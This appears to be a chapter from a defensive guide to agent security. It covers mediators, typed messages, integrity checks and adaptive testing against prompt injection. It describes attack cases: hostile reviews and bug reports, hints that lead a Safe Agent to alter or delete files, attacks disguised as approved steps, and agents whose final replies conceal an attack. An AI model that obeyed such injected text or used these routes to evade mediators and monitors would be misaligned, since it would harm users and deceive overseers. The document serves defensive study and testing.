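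Android limits how much data one learned component, the hotword detector, can pass on. The detector runs in isolation and listens for the phrase that wakes the phone's voice assistant. Even if someone altered it to eavesdrop, each result could reveal only a little of what it had heard. The limit can't make a result accurate, however, because a false report that somebody spoke the phrase needs no more data than a true one.

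## Checking values that are well formed but wrong

Someone who wants a bug to stay in a program can report it in the wrong file. If the quarantined agent believes the report, it sends a real file name, a line number inside that file and a bug type from the list. The mediator accepts the message because every field is valid, and the privileged agent then searches harmless code or changes code that was already correct. Jacob and colleagues concede that typed messages do not prevent manipulation through misinformation or deception.

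One text can contain both a lie and an injected instruction. In the shopping test, the hostile review told the agent to leave the page and claimed that the product was a banned substance. The two integers passed to the privileged agent can't carry the instruction. But if the quarantined agent believes the claim, it may give the product a support score of 0, and the privileged agent then receives a valid number based on a lie.

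A type defines which values a field may hold, not whether a particular value is true. That depends on something outside the message, such as the code or the contents of a warehouse, so checking it takes evidence that the author of the untrusted text did not supply. It is better to check before acting. Anthropic warns that once a hostile tool result has led an agent to send data out, the action appears in the log only as a successful, authorized call.

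The revised bug-repair system also limits what the untrusted side can choose. A planning model that never sees the report examines a clean copy of the code and writes three possible repair plans. A quarantined judge, which has the report, compares the plans in pairs and returns only the number of the best one. A hostile report can make the judge pick the worst of the three but can't add a fourth. However, the planner starts from the typed message, so a false location in that message can misdirect all three plans.

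### The Clark-Wilson model

Businesses had this problem before they had computers, because a clerk could fill in a form correctly but with false information. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney turned bookkeepers' remedies into a security model. Military work on computer security had concentrated on keeping secrets, while companies worried more about fraud and error in their records. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, specialists responded to the paper by meeting in October 1987 to work towards a model of information integrity.

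Clark and Wilson divide data into two classes. Constrained data items are the records whose accuracy a company depends on, such as its ledger and purchase orders. Unconstrained data items are everything else, including input from outside. Only certified programs, called transformation procedures, may change constrained data, and each must leave the records valid if they were valid before. Separate audit programs, called integrity verification procedures, test whether the records are valid at a given moment, for example by checking that the accounts balance.

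A transformation procedure that takes unconstrained data must, for every possible input, either produce valid constrained data or reject the input. A program that handles ordinary invoices correctly but has undefined behaviour on unusual ones breaks this rule.

The model also requires separation of duty, which divides a sensitive operation among several people. In Clark and Wilson's example, a purchase has four parts: authorizing the order, recording the arrival of the goods, recording the arrival of the invoice, and authorizing payment. Someone who could do all four could order from a fictitious company and pay it for goods that never arrived. The system therefore keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data. Whoever certifies a procedure may not run it. Every procedure also writes enough to an append-only log for an auditor to reconstruct what happened.

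### An agent that proposes payments

Suppose a company uses a quarantined agent to read suppliers' invoices, which are unconstrained data, and propose payments. The agent sends a few typed fields to a mediator, which acts as the transformation procedure and compares each field with the company's own records.

| Field | What the type check establishes | What the procedure compares it with | What can still be wrong |
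|---|---|---|---|
| Order number | The order exists | The supplier named on that order | The buyer should never have placed the order |
| Invoice number | It has the right form | Invoices already paid | The supplier has billed the same work under a new number |
| Amount | It is positive and has two decimal places | The value of goods received, less earlier payments | The goods are worth less than the agreed price |
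| Bank account | The message has no such field | The procedure reads it from the supplier register | Someone has altered the register |

For example, the company orders 40 chairs at €85 each, and the warehouse records the arrival of 38. The largest amount it should pay is

38 × €85 = €3,230.

An invoice for the full €3,400 has a valid amount and matches the order, but it charges €170 for chairs that never came. The procedure finds the error only because it also checks the delivery record. It should then reject the invoice and pass it to an employee, even though it could calculate the lower amount itself. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends rejecting inputs that fail explicit criteria instead of trying to clean them up. A supplier who bills for missing goods may also have made other mistakes.

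The safest way to handle the bank account is to leave it out of the message. Fraudsters often send a company an invoice or letter with new bank details for one of its suppliers. If the procedure always pays the account in the register, the invoice can't redirect the money. Changing the register is a separate operation with its own check, such as calling the supplier on a number the company already had.

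These checks depend on separation of duty. If the agent that proposes payments can also create orders or mark goods as received, it can make any invoice match. Giving those jobs to other copies of the same model is a poor substitute for using different people. Clark and Wilson's scheme relies on dishonest employees having to conspire, but two copies that read the same misleading document can make the same mistake without any contact. The delivery record should come from warehouse staff or a scanner at the loading bay.

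An overnight audit can add up the payments on each order and compare the total with the value of the goods received. This would catch a fault in the payment procedure itself, but only after some wrong payments had gone out. Services are harder to check. When a consultant bills for 30 hours of advice, there is no warehouse count to check the bill against, and the best evidence may be the word of the manager who hired the consultant.

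### Endorsement for one purpose

When the procedure accepts an amount from an invoice, it endorses that amount. In systems with information-flow labels, endorsement is a deliberate decision to treat an untrusted value as trusted for one stated purpose. The corresponding exception for secrecy is declassification, which permits a specified release of confidential information.

A checked value must stay tied to the purpose it was checked for. The check on the chairs justifies paying €3,230 against one order, but not using the invoice's prices in next year's budget or trusting the delivery instructions printed beneath them. If the software only changes the value's label from untrusted to trusted, every later program will accept it for any purpose. The mediator can instead put the order number and an expiry date in a payment record that only the payment program accepts.

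*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* requires a policy to authorize each such exception and the usual enforcement to continue afterwards. The authority therefore comes from whoever owns the privileged system, who may delegate it to a conventional program that consults trusted records or to an employee with a spending limit. The quarantined agent can't endorse its own output. Its stated confidence shouldn't count either, because whoever wrote the invoice can influence that as easily as the amount. The privileged agent can't endorse the output either, because it knows only what the quarantined agent sent about the invoice.

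A value can be wrong even if it comes from a known source, though knowing the source often tempts developers to endorse it. A digital signature on the invoice shows that someone with the supplier's key signed it and that nobody has changed it since. The supplier may still have miscounted the chairs, or an intruder may be using its accounting system. The paper suggests that signed documentation, or a code change from an authenticated maintainer, might justify looser restrictions, but it warns that authentication establishes origin, not safety or correctness.

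Signatures are still worth checking because they exclude impostors and identify someone to hold responsible. A payment system should verify the signature and then check that the amount matches. The reverse case is common in bug repair, where an anonymous report may be accurate. If the report leads to a test that fails before the repair and passes after it, that result is better evidence than the reporter's identity, but only for the behaviour the test covers.

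### Combining many opinions

A shopping agent can only compare sources with each other, because nobody keeps an official figure for how good a product is. Seven honest reviews might receive support scores of 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5 out of 10. Their mean is 3.7 and their median, the middle score, is 4. If a seller then posts three false reviews that each score 10, the mean rises to 5.6, which would make a poor product look acceptable, while the median rises only to 4.5.

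The protection ends abruptly as the number of false reviews grows.

| False scores of 10 added to the seven honest ones | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 6.6 | 5 |
| 7 | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 7.1 | 10 |

As long as there are fewer false scores than honest ones, the median can't go above the highest honest score, here 5. Once false scores are in the majority, the attacker can set the median, and it becomes less reliable than the mean. The defence therefore depends on how hard it is to post false reviews. If anyone can open ten accounts, an attacker can easily get a majority, so the mediator should count only reviews from accounts that bought the product.

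The median can also fail when false reviews are a minority. Honest buyers of a shoe that runs small might give it 2, 2, 2, 9 and 9, for a median of 2. Adding two false scores of 10 moves the median to 9, because no honest scores lie between 2 and 9. Even a small shift can decide a close comparison between two products. A truthful minority can also be lost, since a low score from the one reviewer in nine whose battery caught fire has almost no effect on the median. A separate true-or-false field for safety complaints would preserve the warning, but a rival could set it falsely, so it should prompt a closer look instead of blocking the purchase.

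In Jacob and colleagues' design, the privileged agent takes separate medians of the relevance and support scores, so a review of the wrong product still counts towards support. The mediator could drop reviews with low relevance first. That would remove reviews that cover the wrong product by mistake, but it wouldn't stop a competent attacker, who will write about the right product.

This arithmetic holds only if a separate quarantined call scores each review. If one call reads all ten reviews, an instruction in any of them can make the model return ten false scores, so an attacker can control the median with one review instead of a majority. With separate calls, one review can corrupt only its own score. The calls must not share a conversation or memory, and conventional software should match scores to reviews and count them. Ten short calls cost more than one long one, but they can run at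 the same time on a small model.

Separate calls don't make the model's own mistakes independent. If it mistakes sarcasm for praise, it will misread every sarcastic review, and the median will reflect that error.

### Simplex, a check with a simple controller behind it

Engineers who build aircraft and medical devices often have to use a component that nobody can verify. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a general solution, the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller runs the system as long as its commands are safe, and a simple, verified controller takes over when they are not. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation committee Sha chaired, describes Simplex as combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

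In a later position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. They run the two in separate virtual machines and let the fast program access the list only through a small verified component, which can rearrange items but not add, delete or alter them. That component then checks that the result is in order, which takes *n* − 1 comparisons for *n* items. If the order is wrong, or the fast program exceeds its time limit, the slow program sorts the list.

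Checking that the list is in order is enough only because the interface is narrow. A program that could write any list might return all zeros, which would pass the check but be useless. The component permits only rearrangement, so an ordered result must be correct.

Few outputs are this easy to check. For a physical system, engineers often can't say whether a command is correct, so Simplex tests whether the system could still recover after carrying it out. Let *x* be the present state, *u* the complex controller's command, *f(x, u)* the state that would follow, and *R* the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe. The rule is

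use *u* if *f(x, u)* ∈ *R*; otherwise use the simple controller's command.

For example, a car is travelling towards a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. When the wall is 52 metres away, the complex controller sends a request to hold that speed for another half second. This would leave the car 42 metres from the wall, where it can still stop, so the check allows it. A second such request would leave the car 32 metres away, too close to stop, so the check rejects it and the simple controller brakes. The check only tests whether the car can still stop, not whether driving towards the wall is a good idea.

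Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a real case. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller is based on control laws from the older 747. The aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle. He also cites a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient, yet the system has to be safe whatever the patient does.

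The design works only if faults in the complex component can't corrupt the simple one or the software that switches between them. The simple component must also respond in time and work correctly despite the faults the designers have assumed. If all of this holds, the system never does worse than the simple component would alone on the property the check covers, though not necessarily on others.

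The payment system can use part of this design. Its safe fallback is to leave an invoice unpaid until someone checks it. No program can reverse a transfer once it's made, so the designer has to define recoverable states as those where the company can bear the loss. If automatic payments to one supplier can't exceed €5,000 a day, and staff compare accounts with suppliers every five working days, an error can cost at most €25,000 per supplier before they discover it. With 40 suppliers, the possible loss is €1 million, so the mediator also needs a limit on total payments.

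### Schedulers written by agents

Linux offers this kind of fallback for code that an agent writes. The kernel's scheduler decides which program runs next and on which processor. Since version 6.12, a framework called sched_ext has let users replace the scheduling policy on a running machine with an eBPF program, a small program that runs inside the kernel under strict rules.

In *Towards Agentic OS*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) first gave Claude Code full permissions and an empty folder, without extra safeguards, and asked it to write a basic scheduler. One attempt in three succeeded, taking 33 minutes and costing $6, and the resulting scheduler was slower than Linux's default on some workloads. The agent needed unrestricted control of the machine, could crash it during tests and had no fallback.

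The kernel supplies two of the missing checks. Before the kernel loads the program, its verifier confirms that the program uses memory safely and always terminates. While the scheduler runs, the framework checks for stalled tasks and can remove the scheduler, returning control to the default one. *MorphSched* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) relies on these checks to let a model propose, load and discard many schedulers in turn.

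A scheduler can pass the kernel's checks and still be a bad one. Zhang and colleagues distinguish programs that don't compile or that fail verification from those that run safely but don't improve performance. They also warn that a model told to speed up one program may starve the others to do it. A policy would keep running if it made background tasks wait just under the time that counts as a stall.

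Their system therefore measures background work too. If *T*₀ is the background throughput under the default scheduler, *T* the throughput under the new one and *ρ* the share that must survive, the shortfall is

*V* = max(0, (*ρT*₀ − *T*) ÷ *T*₀).

With *ρ* = 0.85, a machine that completed 1,000 background jobs a second under the default must complete at least 850. A scheduler that manages 600 has a shortfall of 0.25. The system accepts a scheduler only if the shortfall is zero and the main program has met its own target, so it rejects this one however fast the main program became. Across 120 combinations of machine, workload and competing load, the accepted approach improved the main program's performance by 26.5 per cent on average.

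Zheng and colleagues place further checks between the agent and the kernel. Their software analyses the program for starvation and unfairness, which the kernel's verifier doesn't check for, and runs it in a small virtual machine. A program that passes receives a signed token for a limited trial on the real system, and the software restores the earlier scheduler if performance falls. The agent no longer needs administrator rights. These stages cover more of what people want from a scheduler, but the later ones only measure how the program runs on the workloads tried, so an untested workload may still run badly.

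Scheduling suits this method because a poor decision usually wastes only milliseconds and the next one can be better. Reverting stops the harm but does not undo damage already done, such as a machine missing a medical alarm during a stall. Payments, deletions and software releases therefore have to be checked before they happen. Verification also does not guarantee benign intent. A scheduler may favour one customer's programs and still use memory safely, terminate and meet every performance target on the test workload.

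### Human approval

When no record or test can show whether a value is right, designers usually send it to a person. In Simplex terms, the person becomes the simple controller, but people don't meet Sha's conditions for that role because nobody can verify a person and a person may not respond in time. Sha also lists human operators among the complex components that engineers can't avoid.

The 93 per cent approval rate among Claude Code users alone doesn't show carelessness, because careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Anthropic's other observations are more worrying. Approval fatigue appeared within weeks of launch, and experienced users let actions through automatically about twice as often as new ones, though they also interrupted the agent more often. Users have to notice that the agent has gone wrong before they can interrupt it, which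 gets harder as its commands become more complicated and as one person supervises several agents.

Some users turn off approval prompts. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack in which a hostile entry in a company's ticket system led Cursor to leak secrets. The attack worked only if the developer had disabled approval for the ticket system or switched on a mode that minimizes prompts. Other users read the prompt but can't judge a shell command, which is why Anthropic gave Claude Cowork a fixed boundary instead.

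Asking for approval less often can make each answer more valuable. Besides its sandbox, Claude Code has an auto mode that reduces requests by using a model to judge actions. It stops about 83 per cent of overeager actions before they run, which is useful on top of a sandbox but inadequate as the only control on payments. Prudentia also reduces the number of approvals by taking the security rules into account when it plans.

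Fewer prompts improve safety only if the remaining ones include the dangerous cases. Suppose a clerk has to approve 200 payments a day, reads one in five closely, and recognizes 90 per cent of the false invoices among those. The clerk catches 18 per cent of all false invoices. Now suppose the mediator pays the 190 invoices that match the records and sends the clerk only the other ten, all of which the clerk reads closely. If 80 per cent of the false invoices are among those ten, the clerk catches 72 per cent. If only 20 per cent are, the clerk still catches 18 per cent, so the company has saved work but is no safer. Staff should also examine a random sample of the payments that the mediator approved automatically, since that is the only way to learn what share of the false invoices reaches the clerk.

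The mediator should write the approval prompt, because it can fill in values from trusted records, while an agent's summary may repeat an attacker's false claims. A prompt such as "Approve payment of €3,400 for office chairs?" is easy to approve without checking. A better prompt would show that the company ordered 40 chairs, that 38 arrived, and that the invoice is €170 too high. For a change of bank details, the clerk should see the old and new accounts side by side and have to enter the name of the person at the supplier who confirmed the change by telephone.

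## Testing against an attacker who knows the design

An attacker can study a finished interface before attacking it. They may know the message format, the detector's instructions and the limits on each payment, and they can keep trying until something works. An attack designed with this knowledge is an adaptive attack. Most published results for defences, including those on AgentDojo, come from tests using attacks written before the defence existed.

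### Why fixed attacks mislead

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks. Ten target prompt injection, and two target jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

In every attack, the attacker repeatedly proposed texts, scored the system's responses, kept the most promising texts and revised them. In some attacks a language model revised the texts, either by rewriting earlier attempts or by training on the scores. Against one defence, the researchers also used the model's internal calculations to choose better wording. More than 500 people wrote attacks by hand in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

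| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO) | Marks trusted text, repeats the user's request or adds a protective instruction | Above 95 per cent for all three |
| Training (StruQ, MetaSecAlign, Circuit Breakers) | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96 to 100 per cent |
| Filtering (Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard) | Uses a separate model to detect attacks | Above 90 per cent for three, 71 per cent for PIGuard |
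| Secret test (MELON, Data Sentinel) | Runs a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | 95 per cent for MELON, every trial for Data Sentinel |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded in as few as 1 per cent of cases against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and in 2 per cent against MetaSecAlign.

The MELON defence runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if both runs make the same tool call. An automated attacker that knew nothing about this method succeeded 76 per cent of the time. With full knowledge of the paper and the code, the attacker found texts that made the agent behave differently in the two runs, and its success rate rose to 95 per cent.

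On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can't prove a defence robust. At most, it can show that a serious attempt to break the defence failed.

Later studies have found smaller gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the best fixed attacks succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time and the best adaptive attacks 41.8 per cent, averaged across several defences on a small open model. Leading models have also become harder to attack. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks collected in a public competition succeed less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini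 models.

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then built a stronger attacker, in which sixteen agents in eight teams share notes while they search for a text that makes the target call an unrelated tool. When weaker Gemini models ran these agents, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all or nearly all of the 100 scenarios. When Argon itself ran them, it resisted in 87 scenarios over the first 150 attempts and in only 66 over the full budget of 320. Testing with only the weaker attackers would have given an almost perfect score to a model that a stronger attacker defeats in about a third of scenarios. The researchers had switched off all defences outside the model, so these figures measure only the model's resistance.

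A low success rate can also result from a poor choice of attacker. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that stronger models write more effective injections, but that models trained for safety sometimes refuse to write them. Attacks tuned on small open models did not work on GPT-5. The attacker should therefore be a capable model that will write injections, and it should tune its attacks on the system the company will use.

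### Defences outside the model

None of the twelve defences separates privileges or puts a conventional program in charge of tool calls. CaMeL, FIDES and some other designs do, but Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that the evidence for these designs also comes mostly from fixed attacks. The researchers work at LaunchSafe, which builds its security tools on this kind of defence.

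Progent checks each tool call against a set of rules. Conventional software enforces the rules, but a language model writes and updates them. In one test, an adaptive attack targeted that model by presenting the harmful action as a routine step that somebody had already approved.

On three AgentDojo settings, fixed attacks succeeded in 25.8 per cent of cases without Progent and 4.2 per cent with it. The adaptive attack succeeded in 2.6 per cent. It was probably a weak attack, since it did worse than the fixed ones, and Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the disguise made the instruction less persuasive to the agent. They used one hand-written template against a small model, so the result is weak evidence of how well Progent would stop a determined attacker.

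*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gives better evidence for conventional checks. An automated attacker revised its strategies over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code checked each reply before the user received it and let no secret through in 15,000 attacks.

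Narisetty and colleagues say their next experiment will be an attack that uses only authorized actions. Against a narrow interface, such an attack would consist of valid but false messages.

### An order for the tests

Testers should start by assuming that the attacker fully controls the quarantined agent. They can then replace the agent with a program that sends whatever messages they choose, which is easier than persuading a model and makes the tests repeatable. The results also stay valid when somebody invents a better injection. Twin Agent, which passes hints of up to 100 characters to its privileged side, shows that the assumption is realistic. Hu and colleagues inserted an instruction into bug reports telling the quarantined agent to copy out a prepared hint, and it complied in every trial.

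Testers next send arbitrary messages to the mediator. For the bug-report mediator in a repository of 2,000 files, a program can try four line numbers per file (zero, one, the last line and the line after it) with only 8,000 messages. It should also send missing and repeated fields, oversized messages and random bytes, and flood the mediator with requests from many agents at once. Testers should then make the rules unreadable and crash the mediator partway through a request. In every case, the mediator must pass on a permitted value or nothing. Testers should also try every path in the inventory from the agent's own account.

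Testers then give the privileged side the worst messages that the format allows. If the message has closed types, they can choose the values by hand, such as a location in the script that publishes the software. If it allows text, they need an attacker that searches for effective wording. Hu and colleagues gave an attacker model the Safe Agent's prompt, the detector's exact instructions and the response to each attempt. They ran ten 100-round searches for a hint that would make the Safe Agent add a secret code to a file, and ten more for one that would make it delete a file. None of the 20 resulting hints made the Safe Agent carry out the goal in its next action.

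In the last test, Hu and colleagues ran the whole system with these hints planted in the reports for all 232 bugs, and let each repair run to the end. At least one hostile hint got past the detector in 57 runs. The Safe Agent usually checked the hint's claim and went on to find the real bug, but in 11 of the 57 runs (4.7 per cent of all 232) it eventually did what the attacker wanted. In one of those 11, the hint contained a false claim that a file would not load because it lacked a required piece of text. The Safe Agent found the file and searched the code for any rule that required the text before it complied.

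A test that stopped after one action would have shown no failures. A long run gives the attacker more chances and lets the agent reach a harmful action through steps that each look reasonable. The true risk may be higher than 4.7 per cent, because Hu and colleagues tuned their hints to affect a single action, as tuning them on complete runs would have taken too many resources. Automated attackers in general may be weaker on long runs. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the attacker that OpenAI trained and then used to harden GPT-5.6, and lists attacks over several turns among the areas where that attacker has had less training. Human testers are therefore most useful on long runs.

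All of these tests should judge an attack's success by what changed in the privileged system, such as a file, a payment or a sent message. Nasr and colleagues found that attackers can fool models used as judges, and that an automated attacker may learn to raise its score without achieving its goal. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* does not count a forbidden action as a violation if the system blocks it before it runs. Testers should record blocked attempts separately, since they show how much the protection depends on the last check.

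### What a failure rate of 4.7 per cent means

If each attacked run fails with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With a 4.7 per cent success rate per run, an attacker has about a 62 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 runs and a 99 per cent chance in 100 runs. The rate is uncertain because it comes from only 232 runs. Its 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 2.7 to 8.3 per cent, which puts the chance over 20 runs between 42 and 82 per cent.

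Real attempts are often not independent. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which happen to start at the same rate. Attacks on it as a coding agent succeeded in 4.7 per cent of cases with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. The formula predicts 38 per cent for ten attempts and 99 per cent for a hundred. The difference is probably because attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and hardly ever in others, so further attempts on the hard ones achieve little.

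An attacker who keeps trying can still succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout, with no sign that the participants were running out of ideas. But they could switch between models and scenarios, so this doesn't show that any single target keeps failing at a constant rate.

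Hu and colleagues reran their 11 failures five times each, and none of the 55 reruns failed. They concluded that the failures were random. But if a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

For 55 trials the limit is about 5.3 per cent, which is higher than the rate Hu and colleagues had already measured. A system that fails in 4.7 per cent of runs would pass all 55 independent trials about 7 per cent of the time.

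The reruns also covered only 11 of the 232 bugs, chosen because each had failed once, so they were not an independent sample. For any one of those bugs, five clean reruns are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45 per cent. The reruns make it unlikely that the attack works every time on these bugs, but they don't justify lowering the estimate of 4.7 per cent.

Random failures would still be a concern. If any of the 232 repairs can fail by chance, the maintainers can't solve the problem by excluding a few vulnerable ones, and an attacker can try again by submitting another report. This randomness also brings the real risk closer to the formula's prediction.

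Hu and colleagues suggest running each task several times and taking a vote. If three runs failed independently, the attacker would win a majority in 0.65 per cent of cases. But a hint that gets past the detector once may well do so again. If the detector made the same decision in all three runs, the attacker would still win in about 2.4 per cent of cases, and the company would pay for three runs instead of one.

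Testing alone can rarely establish a very low failure rate. Suppose a company expects 1,000 attacked runs a year and will accept a 10 per cent chance that any of them succeeds. It needs a failure rate of at most about 0.01 per cent per run, and showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 28,000 test runs with no successful attack. The result would still apply only to attacks like the ones in the test.

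### Claims from design and claims from measurement

Twin Agent depends on two kinds of claims about an interface. The first kind doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. If the mediator cuts every hint at 100 characters, for example, no clever wording can make a hint longer. Such a claim still needs testing because a programming error or a forgotten path could make it false, but testers only need to look for a single counterexample. The second kind describes how a model usually behaves, and its failure rate can change with the next attacker.

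| Claim | Basis | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Text from the bug report reaches the Safe Agent only in hints | Design | A path missing from the inventory |
| No hint exceeds 100 characters | Design | An error in the length check |
| The detector stops hostile hints | Measurement: at least one got through in 57 of 232 runs | Better wording, or a change of detector |
| The Safe Agent ignores hostile hints that get through | Measurement: it failed in 11 of those 57 runs | A new model, a longer run or a stronger attacker |
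| A misled Safe Agent can't publish software | Design, if it has no credentials for publishing | A credential left within its reach |

The last claim limits the damage when the measured ones fail. At a failure rate of 4.7 per cent, about one attacked report in 21 produces a bad patch, which a reviewer can still catch, instead of a compromised release. A single attack success rate doesn't show this difference, so a buyer should ask the vendor which claims would still hold if every model in the system obeyed the attacker.

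### An acceptance list

Before the interface goes into use, its designers should be able to show the following.

| What to show | Evidence | Reason to reject |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't go around the mediator | Attempts on every path in the inventory | Any path that works |
| The mediator passes on only permitted values | Arbitrary messages, overload and deliberate crashes | Any other output |
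| The worst permitted message does tolerable harm | A list of the worst values and what each one caused | A loss that the system's owner has not agreed to bear |
| Attacks on complete runs rarely succeed | The attacker's model and budget, the number of runs and the confidence interval | An upper limit too high for the expected number of attacks |
| Staff can stop the system | A drill in which they revoke credentials and end a run | Any privileged action that still goes through |

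Designers should also report how much the protection reduces performance, using the same model and tasks with and without it. They should give separate figures for each kind of work, because an average can hide a large loss. Progent reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2 to 27.1 per cent on average. Completion of banking tasks did not fall, but completion of office tasks fell from 56.3 to 28.5 per cent with no measured gain in security, because no attack had succeeded on them even without Progent. The protected runs also needed about 15 times as many model calls. Narisetty and colleagues also recommend reporting how often the system asks a person for approval.

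Once the interface is in use, its operators should watch for a rise in refusals or detector alarms, repeated hints, values close to their limits, and privileged actions unrelated to the message that prompted them. The agent's own account of its work is a poor signal of an attack. In most of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final reply gave no sign of it.

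Someone has to act on these signals. OpenAI's staff had several warnings before they understood what led to the Hugging Face breach. In a commentary for SC Media, Ziv Karliner of Pillar Security advises companies to make a named person responsible for responding to alerts. Operators can check the whole chain by sending a forbidden message at an unannounced time and measuring how long that person takes to respond.

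Karliner also recommends repeating the relevant tests whenever models, tools, integrations or permissions change materially. Which tests are relevant depends on the change.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Message format, permitted values or mediator code | Arbitrary messages, worst permitted messages, and complete runs |
| Privileged model, its prompt or the detector | Worst permitted messages and complete runs |
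| Quarantined model | Task completion, and attempts to go around the mediator |
| New tool, service or permission | The inventory of paths, then complete runs |
| Many more runs per day | No new attack test, but a new calculation of the total risk |

A new quarantined model needs less testing than a new privileged one because earlier tests were designed for a hostile quarantined model. The new model may still be better than its predecessor at finding ways around the mediator.

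The measured claims also need retesting when attackers gain access to a stronger model, even if the company has changed nothing. The company can repeat the worst-message and complete-run tests after each major model release, using the new model as the attacker.
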